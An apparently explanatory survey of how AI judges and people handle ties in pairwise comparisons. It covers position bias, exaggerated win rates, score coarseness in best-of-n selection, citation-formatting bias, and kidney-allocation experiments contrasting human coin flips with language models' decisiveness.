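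In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges often agree on how two responses differ even when they disagree on which is better. They asked 21 models to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two judges picked opposite winners, they still agreed 86% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. On one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, although all of them found the second plan more specific and nearly all found the first more insightful. Seven human raters who compared 21 selected pairs also agreed more often on attributes (93%) than on overall winners (58%).

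A person who sees such a trade-off may press "tie" because the responses are incomparable. The AI judges usually picked a winner, and they did so systematically, since the weights that best predicted a judge's choices were much the same in different halves of the data. These weights differed between judges, so a judge with different priorities could reverse a decisive verdict on such a pair.

Differences in priorities do not explain every disagreement. When judges picked opposite winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer only 66% of the time. Some of these disagreements are probably mistakes about which answer is right.

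### MT-Bench: agreement with and without ties

The best-known claim about AI judges is that they agree with people more than 80% of the time, but that figure leaves out ties. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4 with 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, on the MT-Bench questions, and with Arena voters on about 3,000 battles. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question of each conversation.

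| Raters compared | Agreement, ties included | Agreement when both named a winner | How often both named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and Arena voters | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and Arena voters | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude v1 and Arena voters | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The 80% figure therefore covers only about two thirds of the comparisons. In the rest, at least one side recorded a tie, and the published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the Arena voter both did so in only about a quarter of them. The rate for two experts was only slightly higher, at about 27%. So people often disagree about *which* pairs are ties, and a judge could match the human tie rate exactly while tying mostly different pairs.

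More recent judges show a similar drop in agreement. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support responses, any two of the three AI judges agreed 82–91% of the time when both named a winner, and 66–76% when ties were included.

Agreement also depended on how closely matched the two models were. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on evenly matched models and nearly always on very unevenly matched ones. Reversals are therefore most common between evenly matched models, where a tie would often be a reasonable verdict.

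Zheng and colleagues call GPT-4 more "affirmative" than GPT-3.5 and Claude because it gave many more non-tie verdicts. This comparison does not include people, and much of the difference may come from how they recorded ties.

### Verdicts that flip with the order

AI judges often favour whichever response they read first. To correct for this, Zheng and colleagues showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order. They recorded a win only if the same response won both times, and a tie if the verdict flipped.

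They tested how often this happens by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 was consistent across both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on only 24%. Claude favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. So a judge with a strong position bias can get a high tie rate without ever declaring a tie. These ties reflect a preference that changes with the order of the answers rather than a judgement that the answers are equal. When the two answers were identical, all three judges always declared a tie.

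The highest tie rates for AI judges come from flipped verdicts of this sort. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. People had already given one passage in each pair a better grade. The models had to name a winner, and the researchers counted a tie when swapping the order of the passages changed a model's verdict.

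| Model | 2019 queries: ties | 2019 queries: worse passage won in both orders | 2020 queries: ties | 2020 queries: worse passage won in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 10.4% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 7.9% | 30.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 5.9% | 39.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 4.0% |

Qwen has more ties and fewer wrong winners than Llama, but this difference comes from asking about each pair in both orders and counting a flipped verdict as a tie. A flipped verdict is wrong in exactly one of the two orders, so if Yu and colleagues had asked only once, in a random order, half of these ties would have become reversals. On the 2019 queries, Llama's reversal rate would have been 10.4% plus half of 32.0%, or about 26%. Qwen's would have been about 27%, and the other two models' 26% and 28%.

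In the Search Arena result, GPT-4.1 judged each battle only once, with the answers in random order. Some of its 1,102 reversals would probably have flipped if the researchers had asked again with the answers swapped. A second call would have turned those into ties, along with some verdicts that happened to match the voter's.

The models flipped more often when the contrast was smaller, as between a "best" passage and an "acceptable" one, which is what one would expect if flips happen when a model can't distinguish the passages well. But they also flipped on nearly a third of the pairs that set a "best" passage against an "unacceptable" one. In about three quarters of the flipped pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, when a model that rated the passages equally should have been near 50%. This casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' interpretation of a flip as the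 model treating both passages as equally relevant. The results are weak evidence that ties are as common for AI judges as for people.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a better counterexample. The researchers asked models to compare answers to questions about images and allowed ties. GPT-4V tied about as often as the human annotators, while Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM had a strong tendency to name a winner. The researchers suggest that those three models had seen too few ties in training. But GPT-4V matched the human verdict 64% of the time with ties included and 77% without them, so it often tied different pairs from the annotators. The annotators were six of the paper's authors, whose habits may not be typical.

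### Exaggerated win rates

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) call a judge "decisive" if it exaggerates how often the stronger of two systems wins, regardless of how rarely it ties. They had 48 judges, including reward models, assess answers from 63 systems to 500 prompts, and compared the resulting win rates with those from Arena votes. When a system won about 80% of the human votes against a rival, Llama 3.1 405B tended to give it a win rate above 90%.

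Gera and colleagues compare a judge's win rates with human ones by fitting a curve with one parameter, $\alpha$, that converts the human win rates into the judge's. At $\alpha = 1$ the two match. At $\alpha = 2$ a human win rate $w$ becomes $3w^2 - 2w^3$, so 80% becomes about 90%. They exclude ties before calculating any win rate, so ties don't affect the curve.

A statistical model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, helps to separate the two properties. In a simplified version, a rater leans towards one response by an amount $z$, and

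$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(c - z) - \sigma(-c - z),$$

where the cutoff $c$ works like a tie threshold. People and AI judges can have different cutoffs. The judge's lean is the human lean multiplied by a factor $\beta$, plus adjustments for features such as length. A small $c$ makes ties rare, while a large $\beta$ makes the judge exaggerate.

Suppose that people lean towards the stronger system's answer by 1 on every prompt. The cutoffs below are invented for illustration.

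| Rater | $c$ | $\beta$ | Stronger system wins | Weaker system wins | Tie | Stronger system's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 23% | 78% |
| Judge that rarely ties | 0.08 | 1 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 74% |
| Judge that exaggerates | 1.05 | 2 | 72% | 5% | 23% | 94% |

The judge that rarely declares ties has a slightly less extreme win rate than people do, because it also picks winners in close pairs that people call ties. The judge whose win rate is more extreme than people's declares ties exactly as often as they do.

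These comparisons also depend on how ties are handled. Lee found that counting each tie as half a vote for each side, instead of dropping it, shrinks the margins between closely matched Arena models. Counting ties this way would lower the human win rate in the table from 78% to 72%.

A judge can exaggerate win rates without being overconfident about any single pair. Arena votes come from many people with different tastes. If 80% of voters prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones, a judge that consistently prefers detail will give the detailed system a win rate of 100%. Gera and colleagues offer two explanations for the exaggeration: this variety of tastes, and judges' use of shortcuts to recognise answers from strong systems. The study's data cannot settle how much each contributes. The human votes and the judges' verdicts also came from different, though similar, sets of prompts.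 Exaggeration may help when the goal is to rank systems, since the more decisive judges tended to produce rankings closer to Arena's (correlation 0.55).

A judge can also exaggerate differences while often giving ties. Gera and colleagues' judges were generally most decisive when they rated each answer with one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", a scale on which equal scores are likely to be common. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides a clearer case, in which people and an AI judge assessed the same pairs of stories. People preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's only 43% of the time overall, while the AI judge favoured R1 on every quality it scored. On authenticity, the judge scored the two stories equally in 13 of the 20 pairs. The reported preference rate of 62.5% counts each tie as half a win, so R1 won six of the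 other seven.

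## How format and instructions change an AI judge's tie rate

An AI judge's tie rate can change a lot even when the judge and the responses stay the same. In one 2026 experiment, GPT-5 usually gave two responses equal scores but nearly always named a winner when it compared them directly. In another, stricter instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's tie rate on the same pairs from 0% to 89%.

### Equal scores on a 100-point scale

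In the first experiment, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models, and had GPT-5 score every response separately from 0 to 100. Two responses to the same prompt got equal scores 67% of the time.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 values, but that alone doesn't explain its many ties. If it had picked among 20 values at random, two scores would match only 5% of the time, so the scores for each prompt must also have bunched together. For example, if GPT-5 gives 90 to four fifths of the responses to a prompt and 85 to the rest, two responses tie with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%.

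The variance of the scores also supports this. About 74% of it was between prompts and only 26% was between responses to the same prompt. The scores mostly separated prompts that the Llama models handled well from prompts they handled badly, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

### Picking the best of four

Ties are especially harmful in *best-of-n* selection, where a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Landesberg measures how well this works by *recovery*:

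$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{judge}}$ is the average quality of the responses the judge picks, $Q_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random picks, and $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the average for the best response to each prompt. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score, so the pick among them was random. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the pick is 0.74, the same as for a random pick without the judge.

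If scores were fine enough never to tie, and both scores and quality were normally distributed, recovery would equal $\rho$, the correlation between score and quality among responses to the same prompt. This is because a response with score $s$ would have expected quality $\rho s$, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The correlation was 0.27, which would give a recovery of 27% instead of 21%. Coarse scores probably reduce recovery by more than these six percentage points, because they also lower the correlation itself.

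"Quality" here means a reference score supplied with the data. These scores also appear to come from GPT-5, since *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used the same version of GPT-5 as the reference on what seems to be the same set of responses. If so, the experiment measures how well GPT-5's judgements agree with its own earlier scores, and provides little evidence about whether people would agree with either.

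Landesberg also had five other models score responses to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pairs with equal scores | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the fewest ties and the highest recovery. But Claude and Llama gave ties almost equally often, and Claude's recovery was more than twice Llama's. When Claude's scores differed, they were much more informative than Llama's.

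Breaking ties does not by itself make a judge more accurate. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each response, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adjusting the scores for response length also broke ties and slightly raised recovery, but it lowered the accuracy of the remaining verdicts by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

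*TrustJudge* (2025) describes another way to avoid ties, which scores responses using the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible grades instead of the single grade it outputs. These scores are nearly continuous, so exact ties are rare. A researcher can allow ties again by treating scores within a chosen tolerance as equal. The tie rate then depends largely on that tolerance, much as it depends on the researcher's cutoff in the fact-counting method on Search Arena.

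Two responses with unequal scores can also be nearly tied. In the HelpSteer dataset, the response with the higher average score is the winner. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model gave similar rewards to both responses in most HelpSteer pairs.

### The same pairs, compared directly

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both responses at once for 7,000 pairs, and let it answer A, B or tie.

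| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when GPT-5 named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery when picking the better of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 500 of these pairs, one response was deliberately bad, so the recovery figures are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs. The results are more informative for the 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. Accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

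So GPT-5 could detect a difference behind most of these equal scores. But more than a fifth of the recovered preferences, roughly 770, were wrong.

The 78.5% also leaves out about 520 pairs that were tied on both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores. GPT-5 declared only about 270 ties in the whole experiment, and about 77 of them were among the 3,662 pairs above, so at most about 193 could be among these 520. It must therefore have picked a winner in more than 60% of them. Some of these preferences may be real, but neither set of scores supports them.

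The experiment changed the instructions as well as the format. GPT-5 could declare a tie only if the responses were "truly indistinguishable", so it had to pick a winner even when the difference was trivial. A neutral tie option might have produced many more ties, so these results don't show how much of the drop came from seeing the responses side by side.

An AI judge can also declare too many ties. *GenArena* (2026), a study of judges for generated images, used pairs in which people had picked a winner. With a tie option, the judge declared a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs and agreed with people's choice in 54.9%. Without the option, it agreed in 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, just over 70% of the choices that replaced ties were correct, not far below GPT-5's 78.5%. These figures exclude pairs that people had tied, on which a forced choice would always be wrong.

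*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) argues that direct comparison can exaggerate weak or non-existent preferences. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times. They picked winners even though their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, on a 10-point scale. On 8 of the 29 pairs, more than a fifth of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict, which fits Yagubyan's argument. On the median pair, however, only 4–6% did. That looks like a stable preference, though not necessarily one about quality. It barely showed up in the scores, perhaps because both responses averaged above 9 out of 10.

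The advantage of direct comparison may also disappear when there are more than two responses. For 40 prompts with four responses each, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare all six pairs. Recovery was 68.6%, against 79.8% for separate scores. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with direct comparison (12.3% against 26.2%). Yet direct comparison did much better on 3,741 prompts for which only some of the pairs had verdicts (51.3% against 20.7%). GPT-5's 79.8% is too far above the 21% in the main experiment to be explained by chance, so the set-ups must have differed in some other way.

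Asking an AI judge for a probability means it doesn't have to choose between a tie and a winner. Landesberg tried this on 490 pairs. When the judge gave the first response a 40% to 60% chance of being better, that response won 53% of the time. When the judge answered with only "A" or "B", the probabilities it assigned to those answers were much less reliable. Where they averaged 98% for the first response, it won only 61% of the time.

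### Pairs with a known relation

The second experiment uses the constructed pairs from *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, by Liang Zhao, Yong Wang and Jiangzhe Chen. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, tests whether judges favour answers that merely look well sourced, and how instructions warning against this affect ties. In the pairs below, one answer is plain and the other has citation-like formatting, such as source titles and evidence blocks.

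The two answers in an *equivalent* pair differ only in formatting, so the correct verdict is a tie. For example, one question is whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence, but one then repeats it in a citation block. There are 200 such pairs from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 200 from FinQA, whose questions require calculations with financial data.

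A *moderate-gap* pair also has two correct final answers, but the cited one leaves out a step in the reasoning. In one example, both answers say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, and both give evidence about a group called the Mascogos. Only the plain answer explains how the Mascogos are connected to the Black Seminoles. In a *soft-gap* pair, both answers give the same main evidence, and the plain one is slightly more specific. The cited answer is weaker in both sets, so a judge that favours citations will make visible mistakes.

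Two graduate students checked 100 moderate-gap pairs and 100 soft-gap pairs without knowing which answer the researchers expected to win. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the moderate-gap pairs and judged the other nine to be ties. In the soft-gap pairs, both preferred the plain answer only once, and at least one of them declared a tie in 96. Two annotators are few, but their agreement is evidence that the moderate gaps are real.

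### How often citations won

With no warning about citations, all three main judges often preferred the cited answer in equivalent pairs.

| Judge | HotpotQA | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 44.2% |

Nearly all the other verdicts on the HotpotQA pairs were ties. GPT-5.5 never chose the plain answer, and the other two judges did so less than 1% of the time. Errors this one-sided would teach a reward model to favour formatting, just as a consistent preference for longer responses would teach it to favour length.

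When Zhao and colleagues padded one answer without adding citations, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the shorter answer more than 99% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 92% of the time, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. Source names had the opposite effect. An answer with source titles but no full evidence block won 58.8% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, 28.2% of Claude's and 9.5% of DeepSeek's.

Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to check an answer may reasonably prefer the version that names its sources. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that citations can be part of an answer's quality, but these pairs test whether the judge responds to the content alone.

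Strict instructions to ignore citations removed the preference, and all three judges declared ties on 100% of the equivalent pairs. On those pairs alone, the instructions look completely successful.

### Five levels of instruction

The results on the soft-gap and moderate-gap pairs show the downside of stricter instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested five levels of strictness, from an ordinary request for the better answer to an instruction to declare a tie whenever both final answers are correct. The table gives tie rates on the moderate-gap pairs, with each pair judged in both orders.

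| Level and instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Choose the better answer overall | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1: Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 2: Ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they add needed information | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 3: Judge correctness first, then completeness and specificity | 1% | 28.5% | 21% |
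| 4: If both final answers are correct, choose a tie | 98% | 89% | 85% |

Almost all the remaining verdicts went to the better answer. The judges still chose a correct answer over an incorrect one at least 93% of the time, but they could no longer rank two correct answers.

The jump in ties at level 4 is the least surprising result. The instruction tells the judge to ignore missing support, which is what makes one answer worse, so declaring a tie follows the instruction. Zhao and colleagues treat this level as a stress test. The level 3 result matters more, because Claude and DeepSeek still declared ties on more than a fifth of the comparisons even though the instruction explicitly allows the judge to prefer the answer with more complete support.

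Many of those ties depended on the order of the answers. At level 3, Claude declared ties on 42 of the 100 pairs and in 57 of the 200 comparisons, which covered each pair in both orders. If the 42 include every pair with a tie in either order, 27 of them were ties in one order only. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 24 out of 33. The human annotators had called nine pairs ties, and each AI judge declared ties on only about five of those.

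The soft-gap pairs show how little warning the judges needed.

| Judge | Worse, cited answer wins: level 0 | Level 1 | Ties: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 0% | 32.2% | 78.5% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0% | 51.5% | 80.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 24.5% | 0% | 70% | 97.5% | 99% |

The mildest warning, level 1, eliminated wins for the worse answer and added at most three percentage points of ties on the moderate-gap pairs. On these two sets, the stricter levels therefore couldn't reduce wins for citations any further in the soft-gap pairs, and they mainly turned preferences for the better answer into ties. Level 1 largely avoided the trade-off that Zhao and colleagues describe between reducing bias and detecting real differences here.

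The same instruction can also affect judges differently depending on the material. On 50 moderate-gap pairs from FinQA, where the weaker answer skips a step in the calculation, Claude at level 3 still chose the better answer 94% of the time, compared with only 46% for DeepSeek. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek had been slightly better than Claude.

Small changes of wording mattered less than a rule requiring a tie whenever the final answers matched. Claude chose the better FinQA answer 91–95% of the time under three paraphrases of levels 2 and 3, but declared a tie every time under a fourth version that included this rule.

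### Removing the formatting before judging

Zhao and colleagues also tried a method called TRACE. The judge model first converts both answers into records that list the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning and any missing support, but leave out source titles and citation marks. It then compares the records without seeing the original answers.

On the HotpotQA moderate-gap pairs, GPT-5.5 then chose the better answer 99% of the time, Claude 100% and DeepSeek 97%. Two smaller open models also did well. Qwen2.5-14B reached 98.5%, and Gemma-3-12B, which had declared ties in 57% of comparisons at level 3, reached 96.5%. With this method, the judges also still declared ties when they should. In 400 comparisons between complete answers with and without citations, GPT-5.5 declared a tie every time, Claude 399 times and DeepSeek 372 times.

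This does not show that hiding citations is enough to make the comparison reliable. The first step asks the judge to write down missing support, the flaw that makes the weaker answer worse. Much of the judging may therefore happen before the second step, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. TRACE also costs more than five times as much as a single comparison.

### Three kinds of tie

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie by the type of pair being judged. A tie on an equivalent pair is correct. A tie on a soft-gap pair may be *calibrated*, meaning the judge is undecided where people are also undecided. A tie on a moderate-gap pair is a loss of *resolution*, because the judge has failed to report a difference that people can see.

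A tie rate alone doesn't show whether a judge declares ties on the right comparisons. Under the level 3 instructions, GPT-5.5 declared ties on 99% of the soft-gap comparisons and 1% of the moderate-gap ones, so its tie rate on an equal mixture of the two would be 50%. A judge that ignored the answers and declared a tie on every second pair would have the same rate. So would a judge that missed half of the real differences in a set of only moderate-gap pairs, or one that preferred one answer in half of a set of equivalent pairs.

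The calibrated kind is the hardest to establish. Zhao and colleagues wrote the plain answers in the soft-gap pairs to be slightly more specific, so a judge that prefers them may be noticing a small difference that people overlook or consider too minor to matter. Claude chose the plain answer in 38.5% of these comparisons at level 0. Most of those choices were unjustified by the annotators' standard but correct given how the pairs were built.

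GPT-5's equal scores in Landesberg's experiment are hard to classify for a similar reason. The reference scores differed in 87% of the pairs that GPT-5 scored equally, which suggests lost resolution. But nobody asked people to compare those responses, so some of the differences may be as slight as those in the soft-gap pairs.

TraceJudgeBench also has no category for incomparable answers. In its soft-gap and moderate-gap pairs, the plain answer is at least as good as the cited one in every respect apart from the citations, so the judge never has to weigh one strength against another.

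## Kidney allocation: people flip a coin, language models choose

Experiments on kidney allocation ask people and language models to weigh one strength against another. Two patients need a transplant, but only one kidney is available. Respondents see each patient's age, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependent children. They are told that the patient who misses out will probably die within a year, and they can give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin.

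In the kidney allocation task, every difference between the patients appears as a number on the screen, so people who flip a coin have probably noticed how the patients differ. By contrast, a rater who compares two long answers may overlook a difference between them.

### How often people flip

In their first study, McElfresh and colleagues recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Two groups answered the same 15 questions. The 62 people in one group could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, while the 60 in the other had to choose.

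The first group flipped a coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). The rate ranged from 11% to 56% across questions. The coin flips had little to do with disagreement between people, as four of the questions show.

| Question | Coin allowed: more popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin | Forced choice: more popular patient | Less popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 54 | 6 |
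| 13 | 29 | 4 | 29 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 42 | 18 |
| 11 | 41 | 12 | 9 | 43 | 17 |

On question 10, more than half of the first group flipped a coin, yet nine in ten of the second group chose the same patient. If the coin-flippers had valued the two patients equally, the forced vote should have been nearer 64% to 36%. On questions 4 and 11 few people flipped, but the forced votes were much more divided. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the number of coin flips and the size of the forced-choice minority is zero. (This treats the 2 flips printed for question 1 as a misprint for 26, the number the totals require.)

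McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people flipped a coin when that was an option, but when they had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. They probably saw which patient had the advantage but thought it too slight to decide who lives.

This pair is also a small improvement test. Two identical patients are presumably equal in value, and one drink fewer makes one of them slightly better, but most people still don't choose between them. Incomparability can't be the reason, because the patients differ in only one respect and people agree which patient it favours. So if a rater still reports a tie after a small improvement, they may just want a stronger reason before choosing.

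A reward model's gap between the two patients depends heavily on how the coin flips are handled. On question 10, the forced votes give a reward gap of $\log\frac{54}{6}$, or 2.2. Dropping the coin flips from the first group's answers gives 1.5, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 0.56.

### Five formulas for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to work out why people flip. In a second study, 132 people each judged 40 randomly generated pairs and could flip a coin instead of choosing. The researchers set aside the 26 who never flipped and fitted several models to the answers of each of the other 106.

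Each model gives patient $i$ a utility $u(i)$, which is a weighted sum of the three numbers, and gives the person a threshold $\lambda$. Every possible answer then gets a score: $S_1$ for choosing the first patient, $S_2$ for choosing the second and $S_0$ for flipping the coin. The probability of answer $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}.$$

The models differ in how they calculate the scores. In every model, $S_2$ is $S_1$ with the patients swapped, and $u_n(i)$ is the part of the utility that comes from a single attribute, such as age.

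| Person flips when | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | People it predicted best | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $\lambda$ | 29 | 43% |
| The patients are too different | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $2\lvert u(i)-u(j)\rvert-\lambda$ | 11 | 41% |
| Neither is deserving enough | $u(i)$ | $\lambda$ | 8 | 41% |
| Both are very deserving | $u(i)$ | $2\min\{u(i),u(j)\}-\lambda$ | 22 | 44% |
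| Neither is better in every respect | $\min_n\,(u_n(i)-u_n(j))$ | $\lambda$ | 0 | 39% |

Suppose two patients have the same utility. In the "too similar" model with $\lambda = 0.5$, the chance of a coin flip is 45% whatever that utility is. In the "both deserving" model with $\lambda = 1$, the chance is 45% if each patient has a utility of 1.5, but only 16% if each has a utility of 0. As with "both good" and "both bad" votes, a Bradley–Terry reward model would treat these two cases alike.

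The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a person's 40 answers and tested it on the other 20. The last column shows the probability that the model typically gave to the answer the person chose, calculated from the median test result. Random guessing would give 33%. A small neural network predicted best for 30 people, but for the median person it did slightly worse than guessing. Two simpler baselines predicted best for the remaining six.

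"Too similar" and "both deserving" did best among the five, but the differences are slight, and 20 answers are too few to establish one person's reasons. When McElfresh and colleagues fitted models to whole groups, "too similar" did better than "both deserving" in a sample of 100 people and worse in a sample of 20.

The formula for "both deserving" also depends partly on how similar the two patients are, because the coin outscores the better patient only if the worse patient's utility exceeds $\lambda$ by more than the difference between the two patients' utilities. The formula's good fit is therefore not clear evidence that people flip because both patients are deserving. The vote on question 10 is stronger evidence than these fits that people flip between unequal patients.

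The conflict model in the last row did worst, but this doesn't rule out conflict as a reason. The model scores each patient only on the attribute where they compare least well, and McElfresh and colleagues present it as one possible formula.

Interviews suggest that conflict is common. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain their choices between patients described by six attributes each. One participant thought the positives and negatives cancelled out, so they chose the patient who had waited longest. Another was "in a spot of indecisiveness" and decided by expected years of life.

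Six of the 20 participants lacked confidence in their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute mattered. None of the five formulas covers missing information or a preference that forms while the person is answering. But the interviews probably overstate how often this happens, because Keswani and colleagues deliberately included two pairs on which many people in an earlier study had changed their answers.

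### Nine language models, the same patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, by John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce, gave language models 14 of these scenarios. The patients differ in one attribute in nine scenarios and in several attributes in the other five. The 2025 version tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a 2026 revision added Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered the series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

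The human answers appear to come from the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, in which people flipped a coin about 30% of the time. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which flipped most often, did so much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues show the models' rates in charts rather than as numbers.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had little credible effect on how often models chose to flip a coin. The usual temperature is 1, and DeepSeek-R1, Llama and the two older Gemini models never flipped at 0 or 2. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped at 2, but they often produced gibberish at that setting, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear answer.

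Perhaps the models were only reluctant to use a coin. To test this, Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with one of four statements:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models rarely chose these either, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose them. McElfresh and colleagues offered people only the coin flip, so there are no human rates for comparison.

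The conversation history had some effect. When the researchers asked about each scenario in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose a coin flip in two of the three scenarios where the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama always did so in one. Coin flips made up 14% of all answers for Gemini and 7% for each of the other two, still less than half the human rate. But the models chose them for pairs similar to the patients with three and four drinks. Some of the models' decisiveness may therefore come from continuing a pattern of naming patients earlier in the conversation.

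### One model asked sixty times

Dickerson and colleagues also compared people and models when neither could choose to flip a coin. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, while the eight models in the 2025 version did so in 0.2% to 6.3%. The researchers contrast the variety of human judgements with the models' determinism.

However, asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. The human minority votes could all come from people with firm but different views. In the 2026 revision, Dickerson and colleagues conclude that a model's random variation does not approximate the differences between people.

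The comparison works better for coin flips, because a single respondent can flip regardless of what others think. But each model is still only one respondent, and some people never flip either. In the second study by McElfresh and colleagues, 26 of 132 people never flipped in 40 pairs. Nine people picked at random from that study would include about two who never flipped, while at least four of the nine models seem never to have flipped in the main set-up. The models flip less than the average person, but a model that never flips is behaving like about a fifth of the people in the study.

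Repeating the same prompt can also hide unstable preferences. When Dickerson and colleagues swapped the order of the two patients, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the scenarios and Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 21%. The preferred patient never changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the changes occurred in scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

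Another experiment used 28 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave drinking priority over age when their earlier answers were in the conversation, but gave age priority when each question stood alone. A person with such unsettled priorities might well have wanted to flip a coin. The models' answers look decisive, but the preference behind them depends on how the questions are presented.

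### Training models to flip

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on the answers from the second human study, training on 30 answers from each of the 132 people and testing on each person's remaining 10. They did this separately for the group that could flip a coin and the group that could not. The table shows how often each model, and two simpler methods trained on the same data, correctly predicted a person's answer.

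| Model | Forced choice: before | After | Coin allowed: before | After |
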